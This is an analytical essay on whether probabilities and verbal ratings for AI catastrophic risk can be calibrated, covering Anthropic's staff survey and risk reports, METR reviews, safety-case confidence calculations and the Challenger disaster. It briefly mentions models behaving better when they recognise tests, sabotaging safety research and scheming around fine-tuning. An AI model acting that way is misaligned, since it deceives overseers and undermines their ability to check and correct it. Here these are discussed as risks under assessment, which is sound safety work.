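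The trial is good evidence that skilled people can misjudge how AI affects their own work, even right after doing it. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's survey, because the developers used tools from early 2025 and were judging their own speed rather than a model's ability to replace somebody. The developers thought AI was more useful than it was. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, they overestimated Opus 4.6 and the risk was even lower than they believed.

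But the survey also asked staff to imagine what the model could do with better scaffolding and tools. METR was especially sceptical of these answers when staff had spent little time with a model. Someone who has seen only a model's ordinary performance may underestimate what a skilled team could get out of it, which would make a survey falsely reassuring.

The survey contains another sign that such estimates are unreliable. Anthropic's 16 respondents estimated that Opus 4.6 increased their productivity by 30 to 700 per cent, with a median of 100 per cent and a mean of 152 per cent. In an earlier survey described on Anthropic's page on societal impacts, staff reported a boost of 50 per cent. Some people probably do gain much more than others because their jobs differ, but nobody measured these gains, so we cannot tell how much of the spread comes from poor judgement.

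### Would a "less than 1 per cent" answer help?

METR recommended adding an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people write any percentage. Sixteen answers below 1 per cent would have supported the claim that staff thought the model was nowhere near the threshold, but the survey Anthropic ran could not support it.

We would still need to know how often such answers are wrong. When the NATO officials, and even the practised tournament volunteers, were most confident, they were wrong far more often than their answers implied. If Anthropic's staff were similar, a risk they put at "less than 1 per cent" might really be several per cent. METR's proposal would show what the staff believe but would not resolve METR's own doubt about their calibration.

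A record of past answers might show whether the respondents' estimates are calibrated. Answers to the survey question, unlike estimates of the risk of catastrophe, can be checked after three months if Anthropic defines what would count as a replacement and seriously tries to build one. Anthropic could ask the same people for a percentage each time it develops a new model and score their answers later.

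It would accumulate evidence slowly, however, because all 16 answers about a model depend on the same outcome. Even if six models in a row failed to qualify, that result would still be compatible with each having had a chance of qualifying as high as 39 per cent. Questions with more varied outcomes would be more useful. For instance, staff could estimate the chance that a model will finish each of 50 real week-long projects without help. Comparing those estimates with the results would show whether their low percentages were reliable.

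METR expected Anthropic to correct the account of the respondent who never answered directly, and to state that the improvements in the survey question were only "modest". These changes would make the description more accurate without altering the evidence.

By its next risk report, in August 2026, Anthropic had a more direct test. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes a benchmark called CoBench, which measures how often a model finds the cause of technical problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. An unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent. Anthropic thought a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent. The staff's opinions had also become harder to dismiss, because a substantial number of engineers now thought AI might replace junior employees within several months.

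Anthropic's policy now sets the threshold for automated R&D at the point where AI's help doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's researchers were working significantly faster because of AI, but the company did not think they had reached that point, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It rated the risk as "low" and was less confident in this than before. Although it had set two numerical thresholds for the capability, it repeated its February statement that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood of catastrophe.

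Mowshowitz expects that if a model crosses such a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will rewrite the threshold or find another reason to ignore it. A mild example came in February, when Opus 4.6 crossed the 0.6 threshold and Anthropic turned to other evidence. That was defensible because the test could only rule an ability out. The 85 per cent threshold for CoBench will be more informative if Anthropic states in advance what it will do when a model reaches it.

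### "Very low but not negligible"

Anthropic has also rated the risk of sabotage, in which a model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with them in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by distorting the results of safety research. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk from that summer's models. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". The omission of "fully" may mean that the risk had grown, or it may only be an editor's change to shorten the phrase.

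"Not negligible" means that the risk shouldn't be treated as zero, but doesn't specify its size. Anthropic did give a number for one phrase. In its discussion of sabotage, it was most concerned about a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, and a footnote gives the example of a relative increase of at least 50 per cent. A 50 per cent increase would raise a likelihood of 2 per cent to 3 per cent, so the absolute change depends on how likely the catastrophe already was.

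In its review of the sabotage report (2026), METR again agreed with the rating but wanted better support for it. It was most concerned that Opus 4.6 might have behaved better in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests. METR also found some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. It was more confident in the rating because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

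METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* has since examined a related danger without starting from a developer's conclusion. It assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against the companies' wishes. The companies let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, the working notes that models write before they answer. METR considered which harmful actions the agents could take, why they might take them and whether they would have the opportunity. The companies decided which private evidence METR could publish but could not edit its conclusions.

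### Raising the rating to "low"

In August Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, the broader category that now includes sabotage, from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic as saying it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it had chosen "low" out of caution because uncertainty had increased.

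Anthropic may have made this change because it thought catastrophe had become more likely, or because it thought its estimate had become less reliable. Intelligence agencies report the second separately, as lower analytic confidence. Since Anthropic changed a word that appears to express likelihood, a reader can't tell how much each reason contributed.

Anthropic also set out its reasoning about misalignment as a formula. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on LessWrong, reconstructs it. For each kind of misalignment, the risk is

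probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The risks from each kind are then added together. For misalignment that Anthropic already knows about, the three factors are "high", "low" and "low". To multiply them, a reader has to guess what number each word stands for. If "high" is 90 per cent and each "low" is 10 per cent of its maximum, the product is 0.9 per cent of the worst possible harm. If each "low" is 1 per cent, the product is 0.009 per cent. The post also reports finding no rating for the harm that undetected, pervasive misalignment would cause.

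Verbal risk ratings can be inconsistent even when no numbers are attached. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic gave a separate rating of "low" to the risk that somebody might deliberately make a model misaligned. That risk is part of the overall risk, which can't be smaller than any of its parts. If "low" means the same thing throughout, the overall risk could never have been "very low", whatever happened with the cybersecurity incidents.

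Anthropic also changed one of February's ratings later, after discovering that about 133 million exchanges with outside contractors had gone through its models without the filters against biological weapons. The gap had lasted nearly a year and involved about 50,000 people. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic used another model to search the contractors' messages. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests of its safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

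Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased the danger in practice. But discovering it made Anthropic think other such gaps were more likely, so it raised its February rating for weapons from "very low" to "low". This was sensible, and it shows that the ratings can change in response to evidence. But without a scale, nobody can check whether Anthropic raised the rating enough.

### The percentages for biological weapons

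The August report did contain percentages for one threat, a well-resourced group creating and using a new biological weapon far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic described each step as "plausible but unlikely" and the whole sequence as "highly unlikely". Mowshowitz gives the ranges it attached to the steps:

| Step | Anthropic's range |
| --- | --- |
| A given group tries to make such a weapon | 1–10% |
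| An attempt succeeds | 1–10% |
| A successful group's weapon is used, deliberately or by accident, within a decade | 5–20% |

For a single group, multiplying the low ends gives a 1 in 200,000 chance, and multiplying the high ends gives 1 in 500. Mowshowitz reports overall estimates of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which are ten times higher at both ends and would fit a world with about ten such groups.

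A reader who knew only the official scales for these words would overestimate the danger many times over. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45 per cent on the US intelligence scale, but no more than 20 per cent for any of Anthropic's steps. "Highly unlikely" means about 10 to 20 per cent on the British scale, but at most 2 per cent per decade here.

The ranges also let critics argue about particular numbers. Mowshowitz makes two objections that nobody could have made to the words "very low". He thinks countries would be much more likely to attempt such a weapon if they expected to succeed, and that 5 to 20 per cent is far too low an estimate of the chance that it would be used, particularly by accident. He also objects to treating the high end of the estimates as a cautious upper limit when the whole method is so uncertain.

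The range is wide, but we can derive a central estimate from it if we know how to weight its values. If every value in each range were equally likely and the steps were independent, the average risk from ten groups would be about 1 in 260 per decade. That is much nearer to 1 in 50 than to 1 in 20,000, because the high values contribute most to the average. The middle of the range on a logarithmic scale would be 1 in 1,000.

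### What "cannot rule out" commits a developer to

Developers can also ask whether they can rule out a dangerous ability instead of rating its likelihood. If they can't rule it out, they treat the model as if it had the ability. OpenAI used this wording when it announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached a critical level of capability.

This standard puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a model is safe. It also avoids arguments that would not change the decision. For example, if stronger safeguards are justified at any likelihood above 2 per cent, engineers need not agree on whether the likelihood is 5 or 15 per cent.

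Nobody can rule anything out completely, so "cannot rule out", taken literally, is as broad as Kent's "possible". A developer has to decide how unlikely an ability must be before counting it as ruled out. If one company sets that threshold at 10 per cent and another at 0.1 per cent, they can test equally capable models and reach opposite conclusions, even though both use the phrase honestly.

The standard also depends on how thoroughly the developer tests. A company that runs few tests can rule out very little, which is appropriately cautious if safeguards follow automatically. But if safeguards are expensive, the company has a reason to accept weak evidence. For example, Anthropic could not rule the ability out with most of its tests, so it relied on a survey of 16 staff, with an answer that covered every probability below 50 per cent.

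### The case for words, and the case for numbers

Anthropic's lack of consensus is a serious argument for using words instead of a number. If its experts disagree by a factor of 400, printing "0.1 per cent" would suggest knowledge that they don't have. Journalists would also quote the figure without the caveats. The catastrophe has never happened, so nobody could check the figure's calibration against a record of outcomes.

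Developers can choose some precautions without estimating a numerical probability. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 stronger protections against misuse for weapons than the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. It based that decision on what the models could do, so nobody had to agree on the annual probability of an attack.

How much money and effort a danger warrants depends on its probability. In its February report, Anthropic cited an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. A 1 per cent annual chance of a comparable loss is an expected loss of $160 billion a year, and a 0.01 per cent chance is $1.6 billion. Either probability could reasonably be called "very low". Anthropic also concluded that its continued development of AI passed a cost-benefit test for society as a whole. A reader can't check that conclusion without knowing roughly how large the risk is.

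Describing a risk as "very low" does not avoid the problem of calibration. If the only relevant outcome is a catastrophe, the phrase is just as untestable as "0.1 per cent", and it is harder to criticise. A developer can publish numbers even if its experts disagree. Anthropic could ask each of its experts for a percentage and publish the spread with their reasons, much as Obama's advisers gave him separate estimates for Abbottabad. Readers could then see whether the experts disagreed about the model's abilities or about the consequences of those abilities.

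The signs of a decorative number can be applied to the judgements in these documents, whether they are in figures or words:

| Judgement | Could an outcome count against it? | Has evidence changed it? | What depends on it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff survey: less than 50% within three months | Yes, if Anthropic defines a replacement and tries to build one | Four people gave lower answers when asked again | Whether Anthropic ruled out the capability threshold |
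| Automated R&D: "very low", then "low" | Only a catastrophe | Yes, after six months of faster progress | Unclear, because safeguards depend on capability |
| Misalignment: "very low", then "low" | Only a catastrophe | Yes, after incidents | Unclear, as Anthropic did not slow development broadly |
| New biological weapons: 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade | Barely, because a quiet decade is at least 98% likely throughout the range | No earlier range to compare | The value of prevention, which varies by a factor of 400 |
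| "Cannot rule out" | No, unless the developer defines "rule out" | It should change when better tests exclude the ability | Whether stronger safeguards apply |

The staff survey is the most useful of these, even though it produced the crudest number. Its question was about something people could check within months, and Anthropic used the answer to make a decision. Its percentages could become informative if staff had more answers to choose from and there were a record of how earlier answers turned out. Even a perfect survey would cover only one step of the argument behind the ratings of catastrophic risk.

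## Can confidence in an AI safety case be calculated?

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that uses evidence and a structured argument to show that a system is safe enough for the conditions in which it will operate. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks. Because a safety case sets out the whole argument, a reader can ask how sure its author is of each step. If the author gives every step a probability, one might try to combine these into a single probability for the conclusion.

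### From evidence to the top claim

A safety case starts from a top claim, such as "deploying this model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", and divides it into subclaims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, worked through part of such an argument. It included the claim that if a new type of cyberattack appeared, the developer would detect it and take its model offline within seven days. This had three subclaims:

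- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
- The developer revises the safety case within five days of the detection.
- The developer takes the model offline within one day of the top safety claim becoming false.

The times add up to seven days only if there is no delay between the steps. The authors state this condition separately as a side-claim, because a critic could easily overlook it. The evidence for the third subclaim is a successful test of the shutdown procedure. One defeater, or reason to doubt part of the argument, is that managers under pressure to keep the model running might not follow the procedure in a real emergency.

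Suppose a top claim follows from five subclaims together, and each is 95 per cent likely to be true. If they are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent. If nothing is known about how they depend on each other, it could be anything from 75 to 95 per cent. It is 75 per cent if no two subclaims can fail together, because the five 5 per cent chances of failure then add up to 25 per cent, and 95 per cent if all five fail in exactly the same circumstances. Subclaims often share causes of failure, for example when one overworked team runs both the monitoring and the shutdown, and this tends to push the probability above 77 per cent.

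Dependence between subclaims matters much more when confidence in each one is lower. If five subclaims each have an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 33 per cent if they are independent, but could be anywhere from 0 to 80 per cent if their dependence is unknown.

The top claim may still be true if a subclaim is false. If monitoring took two days, for instance, the developer might make up the time by revising the safety case faster. The 77 per cent is therefore the probability that the argument is sound, and the top claim is at least that likely to be true.

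This calculation assumes that the five subclaims are enough to establish the conclusion. The author may have left something out, such as the possibility that thieves have copied the model and are running it where the developer can't switch it off. If there is a 10 per cent chance of an omission this serious, confidence in the conclusion falls from 77 per cent to 70. The 10 per cent is the hardest number to estimate, because it concerns things the author has not thought of.

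### A trial on a cyber argument

Barrett and colleagues took their argument from a published template for showing that a model lacks the ability to cause harm through cyber misuse. They assessed it with Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases that Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*. It has three stages before the final calculation:

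1. Check that each step follows logically and that the evidence is strong enough to support the claim above it.
2. Search for defeaters, and either refute them or change the system or the argument.
3. Record any doubts that remain, and decide whether the risk from them is acceptable.

For the second stage, Barrett and colleagues recommend using critics from outside the team and outside the company. The people who write a safety case usually want to show that their system is safe, so somebody else has to argue that it isn't.

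The calculation requires a probability for each claim at the bottom of the argument. Some of these claims are forecasts, such as whether executives would shut down a valuable model. Barrett and colleagues proposed estimating these probabilities with the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. As experts, they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them 40 roles, such as macroeconomist and policy analyst. The process ended after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points. The final average gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed less between rounds.

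The researchers first tried this on 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose answers were already known. They reported that the copies were better calibrated than the website's human forecasters, even though the humans had more recent information. The copies also gave less extreme probabilities. The calibration result is encouraging, but a forecaster can be calibrated by staying close to the base rate, and good calibration on public questions may not carry over to questions about a company's shutdown procedure.

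They then asked the copies about eight defeaters in the cyber template. Seven received probabilities between 62 and 73 per cent, including 67 for the objection that developers have an incentive not to shut down their models. The eighth, that models might scheme to get around fine-tuning, received 19 per cent. Over ten runs, the standard deviations were only 4 to 7 points. The procedure is therefore repeatable, but its answers could still be wrong. Copies of one model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 independent experts.

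For the seven-day claim, Barrett and colleagues did not use elicited probabilities. They made up the following values to illustrate the calculation:

| Claim | Probability given its evidence | Its side-claim | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Revision within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Shutdown within one day | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| No delay between the steps | – | 80% | 80% |

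Multiplying the last column gives 17 per cent. A more cautious rule, which does not assume independence, adds up the doubts. The doubts in the seven inputs total 150 per cent, so the guaranteed confidence under this rule is zero. Reaching 95 per cent under either rule would require all seven inputs to be about 99.3 per cent. The seven-day claim is only a small part of the full safety case, which would need even higher figures.

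Barrett and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify 99.3 per cent confidence in claims about future human behaviour. They also found that both rules penalise thoroughness, because every extra subclaim that is less than certain lowers the total. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors correct for this by hand, but the corrections are subjective and make results harder to reproduce. In 19 interviews with practising safety engineers that the paper cites, 13 interviewees had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

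The researchers still thought the exercise improved a safety case, partly because it helps a team decide what to work on. If refuting the evidence that attacks can go undetected for weeks raised the figure for detection from 60 to 85 per cent, the result would rise from 17 to 25 per cent. If refuting the doubt about managers under pressure raised the figure for shutdown from 80 to 90 per cent, the result would rise only to 20 per cent. The team can use this ranking even though nobody should believe the total, because under the product rule the ranking doesn't depend on the other five inputs. Raising 60 to 85 always multiplies the result by 1.42, and raising 80 to 90 always multiplies it by 1.13.

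### Different reasons for having several subclaims

Bloomfield and Rushby have since stopped recommending either rule for general use, because the resulting confidence in the top-level claim is always low and hardly reflects the structure of the argument. Their newer method, in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), starts with the reason a claim has several subclaims. The subclaims may be steps that all have to work, separate hazards, or different kinds of evidence for the same thing. The table shows the results for three subclaims with confidence of 90, 85 and 80 per cent.

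| How the subclaims are related | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All needed, dependence unknown | 100% minus the sum of the doubts | 55% |
| All needed, independent | Product | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before | Product of 90%, 89% and 95%, the last two assuming that earlier steps worked | 76% |
| Separate and equally important parts of the problem | Average | 85% |
| All address the same concerns | Highest value | 90% |
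| Independent evidence for the same claim | 100% minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

In the last row, confidence can grow as it passes upward. Suppose engineers are 95 per cent confident from testing that a program contains no unreachable code, and 90 per cent confident from static analysis, which examines the code without running it. If the two methods fail independently, the chance that both have missed a problem is 5 per cent of 10 per cent, or 0.5 per cent, so the combined confidence is 99.5 per cent. But if the engineers are only 90 per cent sure that the methods are different enough to fail independently, they have to multiply 99.5 per cent by 90 per cent, which gives just under 90 per cent.

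The results in the table range from 55 to 99.7 per cent, so the choice of row can affect the result far more than changing any input by a few points. A developer who wants a high number has a reason to describe its evidence as independent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that assessors who are unsure about dependence try several rows and investigate further if the result changes much.

Whether the average is appropriate also depends on the top claim. In one of their examples, three groups of hazards account for 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the risk, and the assessors' confidence that the system can handle them is 90, 95 and 80 per cent. The weighted average, 90.5 per cent, is a sensible estimate of how likely the system is to handle whichever group of hazards arises. But if the top claim is that the system can handle all three groups, its probability can't exceed the lowest figure, 80 per cent.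 That limit is more relevant when a single unhandled hazard is enough to cause a disaster.

Bloomfield and Rushby also reworked the seven-day example. Each step depends on the one before, so they used the third row and multiplied 48, 81 and 56 per cent. This gives 22 per cent, or 17 per cent with the side-claim about delays included, the same as before. Their method justified the multiplication better but did not make the argument stronger.

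### Sound first, scored second

Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to calculate a probability only after they have judged the argument sound. Each claim must follow from its subclaims and side-claim, and the assessors must have accepted the evidence and dealt with every defeater. Without this rule, averaging could hide a fatal weakness. If 19 subclaims are at 99 per cent and one is at 5 per cent, the average is about 94 per cent. Under Assurance 2.0, the assessors would reject the weak subclaim, and the top claim would be unsupported until somebody repaired the argument.

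Assessors may leave some doubts unresolved, but they have to record them and show that they are small. Bloomfield and Rushby call a doubt significant if it exceeds the threshold for concern by itself, and the team must remove or reduce any such doubt. Minor doubts are each below the threshold, but many of them together could exceed it. For example, a team might accept ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking tool but not a hundred. Negligible doubts would not matter even in large numbers. Assessors can leave acceptable doubts out of the calculation, or estimate the probability that each will do no harm and multiply the result by those probabilities.

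Confidence in an AI safety case is hard to calculate when the danger is new. Barrett and colleagues point out that developers can't test a model for types of attack that nobody has imagined, so they rely on monitoring to catch those attacks after release. If the monitoring is in doubt, developers have to estimate the harm from attacks it might miss, even though nobody could describe those attacks beforehand.

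The remaining doubt about an argument can dominate the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby give the formula

overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

where P is the probability that the argument is right. Suppose an argument puts the annual chance of a major attack at 1 in 10,000, the assessors are 95 per cent sure of the argument, and they would put the chance at 1 in 100 without it. The overall risk is then about 6 in 10,000, and more than four fifths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Even if the developer reduced the 1 in 10,000 to zero, the risk would still be 5 in 10,000.

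### The NASA objection

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 earlier techniques for NASA. They looked for cases where each technique gave an implausible answer and found such cases for nine. For two of the other three, the original papers had no worked example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce.

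One of their examples is an argument that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. When confidence that the list was complete fell from 99.9 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the calculated confidence in safety fell only from about 90 per cent to 86 per cent. An engineer who was almost certain that the list was incomplete would therefore still have calculated high confidence that the system was safe.

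Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids this result. The completeness of the list is a side-claim, so assessors with only 0.01 per cent confidence in it would reject the argument as unsound. If they accepted it anyway, multiplying by their confidence in the side-claim would reduce confidence in safety to 0.009 per cent.

Another objection was that the average depends on how an author divides the subclaims. Two subclaims at 95 and 50 per cent average 72.5. If the author splits the 95 per cent subclaim into ten, each also at 95, the average rises to 90.9. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that the divisions in a real argument are rarely arbitrary, and that confidence in the smaller pieces would change. A simpler answer is to weight each subclaim by its share of the risk. The ten pieces together then count as much as the original, and the average stays at 72.5.

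These replies deal with the counterexamples, but Graydon and Holloway mainly objected to the lack of evidence. Most proposals included an example that gave a plausible answer, but none had good evidence that the technique would work for practising engineers. The best support they found was a survey of 21 safety experts and an experiment that used answers from 31 master's students both to set up a technique and to test it. They concluded that such techniques needed more validation, through controlled experiments or historical studies, before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

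Bloomfield and Rushby's newer method has not met that standard. They too support it with worked examples, and say that the probabilities in one of them were "plucked from the air". They therefore want assessors to rely mainly on logic and criticism, and to use probabilities to compare arguments and decide where more work is worthwhile. Their earlier manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), suggested entering exaggerated values, such as 95 per cent for high confidence and 5 per cent for low, to see which subclaims mattered most. Using probabilities in these ways is reasonable, but a developer can't also quote the overall figure as the probability that its model is safe.

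### Objections from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues doubt that the arguments AI researchers have written are proper safety cases. In aviation, engineers develop a safety case from the start of a design until they retire the aircraft. Decisions made throughout that process make the aircraft safe, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. AI researchers often start a safety case when the model is finished and argue that tests have found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues warn that this could lead to "paper safety", in which a document merely approves a decision already made. Graydon and Holloway recount that Britain adopted safety cases partly to avoid a similar problem, after a committee in the 1970s found that fixed rules encouraged people to comply without thinking.

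They also found a fault in the cyber template itself. It gave evidence for its claim that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack, but no argument for why the evidence supported the claim.

Barrett and colleagues had already addressed the second problem by adding the subclaims about detection, revision and shutdown to their version, though they did not claim that the resulting argument was strong. On the first problem, Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that one of the papers they criticise deliberately focused on deployment decisions and said that its approach could be adapted to training decisions. They think the two kinds of decision should be considered together. For example, filtering dangerous material out of the training data gives a developer a reason to expect a harmless model, and tests of the finished model cannot fully replace that reason.

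The objection applies to the calculation as well as the document. If a safety case leaves out how the developer trained the model, doubts about the training won't be counted under any subclaim, and the overall confidence will be too high. Assessors can allow for this only by raising their estimate of the chance that the argument omits something.

Greenblatt, a critic from within AI safety, goes further and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence because safety cases harm people's reasoning. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Both sides would presumably agree that calculating a percentage from a document written at the last minute is a poor substitute for collecting that evidence.

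### Coherent numbers can still be wrong

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. If an assessor gives five independent subclaims 95 per cent each, but gives 90 per cent to all five being true, the probabilities are incoherent, and the product rule corrects the 90 to about 77. Checking for coherence is useful because people easily forget how fast small doubts add up. But it only makes the assessor's beliefs consistent with each other, and those beliefs can still be wrong.

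An error of a few percentage points in the confidence assigned to each subclaim can produce a much larger error in the confidence calculated for the overall claim. If an assessor's "95 per cent" subclaims are true only 85 per cent of the time, five independent subclaims will all be true 44 per cent of the time, although the calculation would still give 77 per cent. In the Good Judgment Project's tournament, forecasts at 95 per cent came true 90 per cent of the time, which would give 59 per cent for the five subclaims. The NATO officials' judgements at 95 per cent were true 62 per cent of the time, which would give 9 per cent.

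A high result may also depend little on the evidence. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, a program that passes its tests is 99.5 per cent likely to be correct, even though an incorrect program would pass the same tests a third of the time. The result is high because the assessors started by assuming a likelihood of about 98.5 per cent, which the tests raised by only one percentage point. An overly optimistic starting assumption would therefore make the result too high.

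Barrett and colleagues explain confidence in a safety case using the example of a weather forecaster who predicts sun and has been right 19 times out of 20. The forecaster can reasonably claim 95 per cent confidence. AI developers can state the same figure, but they have no comparable record of safety cases to justify it.

### What a record of safety cases would need

To build such a record, developers would have to write their safety cases so that other people could score them later:

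- Each top claim would name a system, a period and a measurable harm, such as "no attack using this model will cause more than $1 billion of damage within a year".
- The authors would record a probability for the top claim and every subclaim before release, and keep that version when they revised the case.
- People who had not written the case would judge the outcomes on a date fixed in advance.
- The record would contain every safety case that the developers wrote in a given period. A study that started from accidents would find only the failures.

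Top claims about serious harm should rarely fail, so most of the information about calibration would come from the subclaims. For example, developers could use real incidents and unannounced drills to check whether monitoring detects new attacks within a day. About 100 independent subclaims, each given 95 per cent confidence, would usually be enough to expose a team that was right only 85 per cent of the time. Checking the 99.3 per cent that Barrett and colleagues needed would be much harder, because about 430 independent subclaims would all have to prove true to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate was at least that high.

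The record would also have to show whether the rules for combining probabilities work. An obvious test is to compare the calculated figures with those of experts who read the whole safety case and estimate the probability of the top claim without calculating it. If the calculated figures scored no better, the calculation would not make the forecast more accurate, though it might still help engineers find weak points.

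Without waiting for accidents, researchers could start by planting a serious flaw in half of a set of safety arguments and checking whether assessors calculate lower confidence for the flawed ones. This would measure discrimination but could not establish calibration, because the researchers would choose the share of flawed arguments, and nobody knows what that share is among the safety cases that AI developers write.

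## Can a probability for a catastrophe that has never happened be checked?

A long enough quiet record can test a claim that something is very unlikely. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the highest rate that the record still allows at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

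In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons, who often read that an operation has had no serious complications. If only 30 patients have had the operation, the true rate could be nearly 10 per cent. A claim that the rate is under 1 per cent needs about 300 operations without a serious complication, and a claim that it is under 1 in 100,000 needs about 300,000.

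The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far below it. To get a single estimate, statisticians start with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible rates before any trials, and update it as results arrive. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting estimates. After 300 uneventful trials, a prior that treats every rate as equally likely gives an average estimate of 0.33 per cent, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives half that. The paper also warns against using the upper limit as a cautious estimate. A patient who did so would reject a new operation with no deaths in 30 cases in favour of an old one that kills 5 per cent of patients, even if everything else surgeons knew suggested that the new one was safer.

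AI has not caused a catastrophe in the nearly four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT. If each year counts as one trial, this rules out only annual probabilities above about 53 per cent. Human extinction could never appear in the record, because nobody would be left to record it.

### Why similar models are not independent trials

Counting deployments instead of years gives a much larger n. Suppose developers have built 30 products on each of ten models, and none of the 300 products has caused a catastrophe. If the products were independent trials, the upper limit would be about 1 per cent. But all the products built on one model share any flaw from its training. If that flaw determines the outcome, the 30 products succeed or fail together, so the record contains only ten trials and the limit rises to 26 per cent. Even the ten models may not be independent, because developers use similar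 data and methods to train them.

Some flaws may also appear only under certain conditions. A model that would misbehave only if it controlled something valuable could behave well in a billion conversations in which it controlled nothing. The 3/n rule assumes the probability stays the same from trial to trial. This is reasonable for a routine operation, but a new AI model may have dangerous abilities that none of its predecessors had.

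With so few real trials, the prior largely determines the answer. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a forum post, makes this argument about unprecedented risks in general. Suppose the annual probability of some catastrophe is either 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent, and an assessor is 90 per cent sure it is the higher figure. After 20 years without the catastrophe, she should still be 88 per cent sure. Her odds would halve only after about 70 such years.

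### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its seven crew. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that working engineers at NASA had put the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers had put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

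All 24 earlier flights had returned safely, but this was little evidence of who was right. If the engineers' figure was correct, the chance of 24 safe flights was 79 per cent, so the record favoured the managers by a factor of only 1.3. The loss of the 25th flight favoured the engineers by a factor of 1,000. Someone who, before the first flight, had thought the managers 100 times more likely to be right should now have thought the engineers about eight times more likely to be right.

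Feynman could estimate the risk roughly without waiting for a second accident, because rockets like the Shuttle's boosters had already flown nearly 2,900 times. They had failed 121 times, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew.

He also estimated the risk from the main engines. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 of the failures in the first half. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. At about 500 seconds per mission, that is 1 in 500 for each engine. Other estimates of the chance that the engines would cause a mission to fail varied widely:

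| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
| --- | --- |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Rocketdyne's engineers were closer to NASA's managers than to the independent engineer, so being an engineer did not guarantee a high estimate.

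The boosters had also shown warning signs. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in their joints, in one case by a third of the seal's radius. Officials claimed a "safety factor of three" because a seal in an experiment had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all. Nobody understood why the damage varied between flights, so nobody could rule out damage three times as deep on the next one.

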